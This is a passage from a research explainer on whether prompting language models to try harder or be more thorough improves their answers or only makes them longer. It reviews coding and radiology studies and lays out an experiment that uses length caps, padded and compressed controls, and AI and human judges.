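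None of the four differences in issues solved is statistically significant, but both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer issues, so the results don't show that the tests were useless. For Kimi and DeepSeek combined, 113 issues went from solved to unsolved and 91 went from unsolved to solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. For GPT-5.2, the margin of error allows a change of up to 2.8 points in either direction.

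The prompts were also more alike than they seem. The standard prompt already recommended testing edge cases, and agents could run a project's existing tests under any of the instructions. Some of the original runs also used different versions of the agent software, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences in results entirely to the wording.

When the task is to write tests, writing more of them isn't a sign of better work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks whether the tests an agent writes catch deliberately broken code, and it reports that stronger models write fewer, more precise tests. This compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a user asks one model to be more thorough.

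### Asking for better code by asking for less

An ambitious prompt can include a request for restraint. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs in stages, extending their own earlier code to meet each new specification. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and hidden tests check each stage.

Under the plain prompt, the agent had only to solve the problem and keep track of the software packages it used. An "anti-slop" prompt listed kinds of wordy and overengineered code to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt required a written plan. Verbosity here is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

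| Model | Stages passed: plain | Stages passed: anti-slop | Stages passed: plan-first | Verbosity: plain | Verbosity: anti-slop | Verbosity: plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The anti-slop prompt reduced verbosity by a quarter to a third. It also made the agents less likely to concentrate the code's complexity in a few large functions. But the agents did not pass more stages, and the two quality prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%.

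Orlanski and colleagues describe this as trading capability for quality. The evidence for a loss of capability is fairly weak. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a drop of 11 stages, from 29 to 18. The plain-prompt figures also come from each model's best run, which would favor the plain prompt unless the figures for the other two prompts were picked from as many runs. On an easier standard, which counts only the tests of core functions, the plan-first prompt did slightly better than the plain one for all three models.

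The reduction in verbosity is much more convincing. It suggests that a model can remove a lot of redundant code without becoming better or much worse at passing tests. Cleaner code mainly benefits whoever has to read and change it later, which hidden tests wouldn't detect. But under either prompt, the code started out better and usually still deteriorated from stage to stage at about the same rate.

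### Are longer answers more often correct?

If length were a sign of careful work, correct answers would tend to be longer than incorrect ones. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, using 34 models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, once from the question alone and once with a report of relevant medical evidence that was the same for all models.

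| What the model received | Median length when correct (tokens) | Median length when incorrect (tokens) | Chance that a correct response is longer than an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 280 | 256 | 52% |
| Question and evidence report | 660 | 668 | 50% |

The last column converts the study's measure of effect size into a probability for a randomly chosen pair of responses. The 52% is statistically distinguishable from 50% only because the study includes thousands of responses. A reader who used length to guess which response was correct would do barely better than chance. People in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but length was almost no help in identifying correct answers here.

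Nobody asked the models to write more, so the study doesn't show how that would affect accuracy. Hard questions may lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, which would hide any benefit of length. The figures also combine 34 models, and some of the weaker ones may be wordier.

When the models received the evidence report, which contained relevant medical evidence, their responses were more than twice as long and average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. Within each row, length made almost no difference to accuracy, so someone who compared only the two averages could wrongly attribute the improvement to length.

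### How far these results reach

The results on multiple-choice questions are evidence against the broad claim that urging a model to try harder generally makes it more capable. They provide much less evidence about coverage. A model asked to be comprehensive may add a useful warning or a second example, but neither earns credit on a radiology question with one correct option. We should therefore expect no improvement on such a question, whether the extra material is valuable or padding.

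Many of the tasks also leave little room for improvement. In the payment experiment, models averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks before anyone offered them money. Some of the others required skills that a model may not gain by trying harder, such as copying a string of slashes and spaces from an image. The digit-sum program had far more room to improve, and a vague request for better work produced its largest gain there.

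Software tests also leave out a lot. Kadam reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. A prompt that led an agent to close security holes would be very useful to whoever runs the software, but a test of whether the program works would show no gain.

Essays and designs are even further from these tasks, because no answer key lists what would improve them. Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation could therefore have made essays better without raising benchmark scores. The judges could also have overvalued what it added. The benchmark results don't help us choose between these explanations.

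A study of code can come closer to an answer by measuring several things, such as whether a program works, how fast it runs and how secure it is. Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, however, only 70 measured any aspect of code quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve.

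## An experiment that separates content from length

Someone with access to a model and a few AI judges can learn more by both changing the prompt and editing the finished answers on the same tasks than by doing either alone. The best prompt to test is an exhortation such as "give it your all", because a scope demand would mix content and length, which the experiment is trying to separate.

### Six versions of each answer

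The researcher crosses two prompts, bare and ambitious, with two length conditions, free and capped. The same model writes all four answers to each task. Two edited versions serve as controls.

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Bare, free | Give the model the task alone |
| Ambitious, free | Add the exhortation |
| Bare, capped | Give the task alone, with a word limit |
| Ambitious, capped | Add the exhortation and the same word limit |
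| Padded | Lengthen the free bare answer to match the free ambitious one, without adding claims |
| Compressed | Shorten the free ambitious answer to match the free bare one, keeping as many claims as possible |

The cap for each task is the median length of the bare prompt's answers over perhaps five runs. A single cap for all tasks would be too tight for some and have no effect on others. The cap also applies to the bare prompt, because writing to a limit can change an answer. AdapAlpaca didn't control for this effect.

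The capped answers should also provide the overlap in length (positivity) that a regression needs. The judges see only the original task, without the exhortation or the word limit, so they hold every version to the same standard.

### What each comparison isolates

The win rates in this table are invented. Each is the win rate of the version named first, and the log-odds are the same results on another scale.

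| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious against bare, both free | 70% | 0.85 | The prompt's whole effect, including any length bias |
| Ambitious against bare, both capped | 58% | 0.32 | The prompt's effect when both answers have the same room |
| Padded against bare | 55% | 0.20 | The judge's reward for length alone |
| Compressed against bare | 60% | 0.41 | The value of the ambitious answer's content when it has to fit the bare answer's length |
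| Ambitious against padded | 66% | 0.66 | The value of the ambitious answer's content when both answers are long |

This judge has a mild length bias, since padding alone wins 55% of comparisons. But the ambitious answer still wins 66% against a padded answer of the same length, so most of its advantage comes from content. The advantage is smaller under the cap, probably because some of that content takes more words than the cap allows.

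Suppose instead that the capped comparison came out at 50%. If the padded answer then beat the bare one 70% of the time and tied with the ambitious one, the exhortation would have added only length. If the padded answer tied with the bare one and lost to the ambitious one 70% of the time, the judge would have no length bias, and the exhortation would have added useful content that doesn't fit under the cap.

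### Why shares belong in log-odds

Under the cap, 8 of the 20 percentage points of advantage remain, or 40%. In log-odds, defined for a win rate *p* as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.32, so 38% remains.

The two scales nearly agree here, but they diverge at higher win rates. If the ambitious prompt won 95% of comparisons without the length cap and 75% with it, 56% of its advantage would remain when measured in percentage points, but only 37% when measured in log-odds.

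Log-odds are the better scale because separate advantages add up on it. Suppose an answer has two independent improvements, each of which would win 70% of comparisons alone. A 70% win rate is 0.85 in log-odds, so in the standard preference model the two improvements together give 1.69, which is a win rate of about 84%. In percentage points, whichever improvement is counted first seems to add 20 points and the other only about 14, even though each adds the same amount in log-odds.

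*Mediation analysis for logistic regression with interactions* includes a definition of this kind, in which the share that passes through a mediator is the fall in log-odds divided by the total. Here that would be (0.85 − 0.32) / 0.85, or 62%. This is not exactly the share due to length, because the cap removes content as well as words, and the prompt's benefit may differ from one length to another.

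Another problem is that log-odds don't average neatly over different tasks, a property called noncollapsibility. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that adjusting an odds ratio for a risk factor can change it even without confounding. *Making apples from oranges* warns that when researchers add a mediator to a log-odds model, the change in the estimate reflects both mediation and noncollapsibility.

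For example, suppose that without a cap the ambitious prompt wins 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% on the other half. Its overall win rate is 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds, while the two groups' log-odds average 1.10. If the cap evens out the advantage so that every task has log-odds of 1.10, the overall win rate rises to 75%. Dividing 1.10 by 0.85 then makes it appear that 130% of the advantage survived, although the average log-odds across tasks didn't change.

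The share is also much less precise than the win rates. With 780 untied pairs in each comparison, the 58% win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but the 38% share has a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 56%, assuming the two win rates are independent. A researcher should report the win rates first and describe the share as approximate.

### How many pairs to compare

The usual formula, given by the *One-Sample Proportion Calculator*, depends on the true win rate *p*, which the researcher has to guess in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% with a 5% two-sided test, the number of untied pairs is

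n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

For a 90% chance, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximation 2.63 / (*p* − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Untied pairs for 80% power | Untied pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,050 |
| 58% | about 305 | about 410 |
| 60% | about 195 | about 265 |
| 70% | about 47 | about 66 |

Ties can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. In Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison, only 46% of pairs had a winner. At that rate, a researcher would need about 1,700 pairs to get 780 untied ones. The pairs should also come from different tasks, since ten verdicts on the same two answers provide much less information than one verdict on each of ten pairs.

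Testing whether the cap reduces the advantage requires a separate sample-size calculation. To detect a fall from 70% to 58% with 80% power, the researcher needs about 250 untied pairs in each of the two comparisons.

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgments and using its win rate to estimate how many more to collect. In one of the paper's examples, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments leads to an estimate of about 731 for the full study. But a win rate from 50 judgments has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot this small is more useful for learning how often judges declare ties and whether the model's outputs stay within the cap.

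A study with too few pairs can easily miss a real effect. Lee proves that when a preference is spread thinly over many kinds of task, no way of allocating judgments can make up for having too few of them. A narrower set of tasks may help, but the result then applies only to those tasks.

### Counting and verifying claims

The controls work only if the padded answer makes no new claims and the compressed answer keeps most of the original claims. A researcher can check this by splitting each version into separate claims and verifying them.

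Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A language model lists the claims in an answer and compares each one with a Wikipedia page, and the tool runs a Google search on any claim that the page doesn't support. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims. Checking an answer costs about seven cents, so checking six versions of each of 1,000 answers would cost about $400.

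Zhao and colleagues used the tool to test GPT-4o, changing only the length they requested. In short biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the added claims were false, nearly twice the rate in the short biographies. The main reason seems to be that the model had already used the facts it could state most reliably. The experiment should therefore count the true and false claims in each version.

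A simple count also rewards repetition. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, found that models could get over 80% of their claims verified by writing obvious or repetitive text with almost no information. Their filter never counts both of two claims if one implies the other, and can give obvious claims less weight. For example, the last sentence of the padded answer on leap years should add little or nothing to the filtered count.

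The researcher should use the same method to count claims in every version. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages that range from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending only on the method.

A claim can be new and true but useless to the reader, so someone who knows the subject should list what a good answer needs before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, they may add an interesting extra from the ambitious answer to the list, and the bare answer will lose points for omitting something they would not otherwise have required.

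### Choosing judges and readers

Each judge should see every pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

The judges should also come from several model families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model favored its own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. A grading rubric didn't eliminate the bias.

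A judge may favor text from its own model family, but this bias should mostly cancel out when one model writes both the bare and the ambitious answers. It could return if a different model pads or compresses those answers, so the model under test should write the edited versions too. The researcher should report each judge's results separately, since length bias varies between judges.

With 1,000 tasks, five comparisons, three judges and two orders, the experiment needs 30,000 verdicts. That is practical for AI judges but not for people. Human raters could concentrate on the comparison between the ambitious and padded answers, where 195 untied pairs would be enough to detect a 60% win rate.

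Some people should also use the answers instead of rating them. Each reader gets one version at random and a task to do with it, such as answering questions about a medical leaflet or editing an email until it is ready to send. The researcher records how long the task takes, how many mistakes the reader makes and how much text they delete. Reading speeds differ, so each person should do several tasks with different versions.

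If readers of the ambitious answer make fewer mistakes than readers of the padded one, the added content was useful. If readers of the padded answer take longer than readers of the bare one and do no better, the difference is time wasted on the extra words.

### Tools for measuring excess length

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench in January 2026 to measure how much models write when a short answer is enough. For each of its 304 prompts, they wrote a minimal answer that is still correct and clear. The score is

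excess length = max(0, *L* − *B*)

where *L* is the length of the model's answer in characters and *B* is the length of the minimal one. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the minimal answer is "Jupiter", so a reply of 200 characters has an excess of 193.

The prompts fall into three groups: vague or empty messages, questions about a single fact, and requests for one line of code. A model's score is the average of its median excess in each group. Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. These scores don't measure quality. Borisov and colleagues expected almost any model to get these questions right, so they didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a blank reply would get a perfect score.

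YapBench could provide a useful side test of the effect of urging a model to try harder. A model told to do its best on "Who wrote 1984?" can't improve on "George Orwell", so any words it adds are excess by the benchmark's standard. YapBench can't measure excess length in an essay or a business plan, because nobody can write a single minimal answer for those.

ConCISE, a metric from Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), doesn't need a minimal answer. A language model shortens each answer in three ways. It writes a summary in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that isn't essential. The score is in effect the average length of the three results as a share of the original:

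ConCISE = (summary + selected sentences + pruned text) / (3 × original length)

If a 42-word answer shrinks to 21, 21 and 18 words, its score is 60/126, or 0.48. An answer that nobody could shorten would score 1. (The paper's definition of its symbols would reverse this scale, but its formula and its positive correlation with human ratings of conciseness fit this reading.)

Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and on padded versions of those answers written by GPT-4o. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.63 with human ratings, depending on which model did the shortening. Its scores also matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more concise 90% to 94% of the time. A word count might have done as well, because the padded versions were much longer by design, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

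ConCISE measures how far a model can shorten an answer. It doesn't measure whether the reader needed the content, so a dense page on the wrong subject could score well and a necessary legal disclosure might score poorly. ConCISE is most useful here for checking the controls, since the padded answers should score well below the bare ones. If the ambitious answers do too, the ambitious wording of the prompt has probably added redundancy.

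### How the controls can fail

A length cap can remove good content. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered 330 questions, first normally and then with an instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. The share that an AI judge marked incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%. The judge tended to overreport missing content, so the two percentages are less reliable than the increase between them.

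Cutting answers off is much worse than asking for shorter ones. When Alyosify and colleagues truncated ordinary answers to save a similar amount of text, the judge considered only 11% of them complete. The truncated answers averaged 6.46 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for answers written under an instruction to be shorter. The experiment should therefore put the length cap in the prompt and never truncate the answer.

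The wording of the cap matters too. When one model was tested with a system that included the 200-word instruction, its mathematics answers grew from 183 to 260 tokens, perhaps because the model treated the limit as a target. "At most" is safer than "about". The instruction also shortened one model's answers by 17.5% and another's by 68.4%, so the researcher has to check that the capped answers are similar in length.

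Even a cap that works will usually cut more from the ambitious prompt's answer than from the bare prompt's, so the 58% in the invented example could understate the exhortation's benefit. But a cap can also improve answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) examined problems on which large models did worse than small ones and attributed the failures to overelaboration. Requiring brief responses raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 percentage points. The problems made up only 7.7% of the total, so the benefit on ordinary tasks is probably much smaller. Comparing the bare prompt's capped and uncapped answers would show whether the cap itself helps or harms.

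Compression has a similar problem, because a model that shortens an answer may also fix its grammar and sharpen its argument. The compressed answer may beat the bare answer only because of this editing. A possible remedy, based on the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed, is to compress the padded answer back to its original length and compare the result with the bare answer. If this round-trip version wins 56% of the time, editing alone may explain much of a 60% win rate for the compressed answer.

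A model asked for a light edit may still change much of the text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to make minimal revisions to another model's answers. The revisions shared 43% of their vocabulary with the originals, measured as the tokens found in both texts divided by the tokens found in either. Two separate answers from the same model shared 39%. Leaving every original sentence unchanged and inserting new ones between them is a safer way to make the padded version.

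The new sentences should neither help the reader nor be obvious filler. In their padding prompt, Ghafari and colleagues forbid new facts but also ask for "extra explanations", which could help a reader. A judge may mark down obvious filler but still reward fluent elaboration that adds just as little. To find out how obvious the padding is, the researcher can ask a separate group of people to pick the padded answer from each pair. If they nearly always succeed, the padding is too crude to represent what an ambitious prompt adds.
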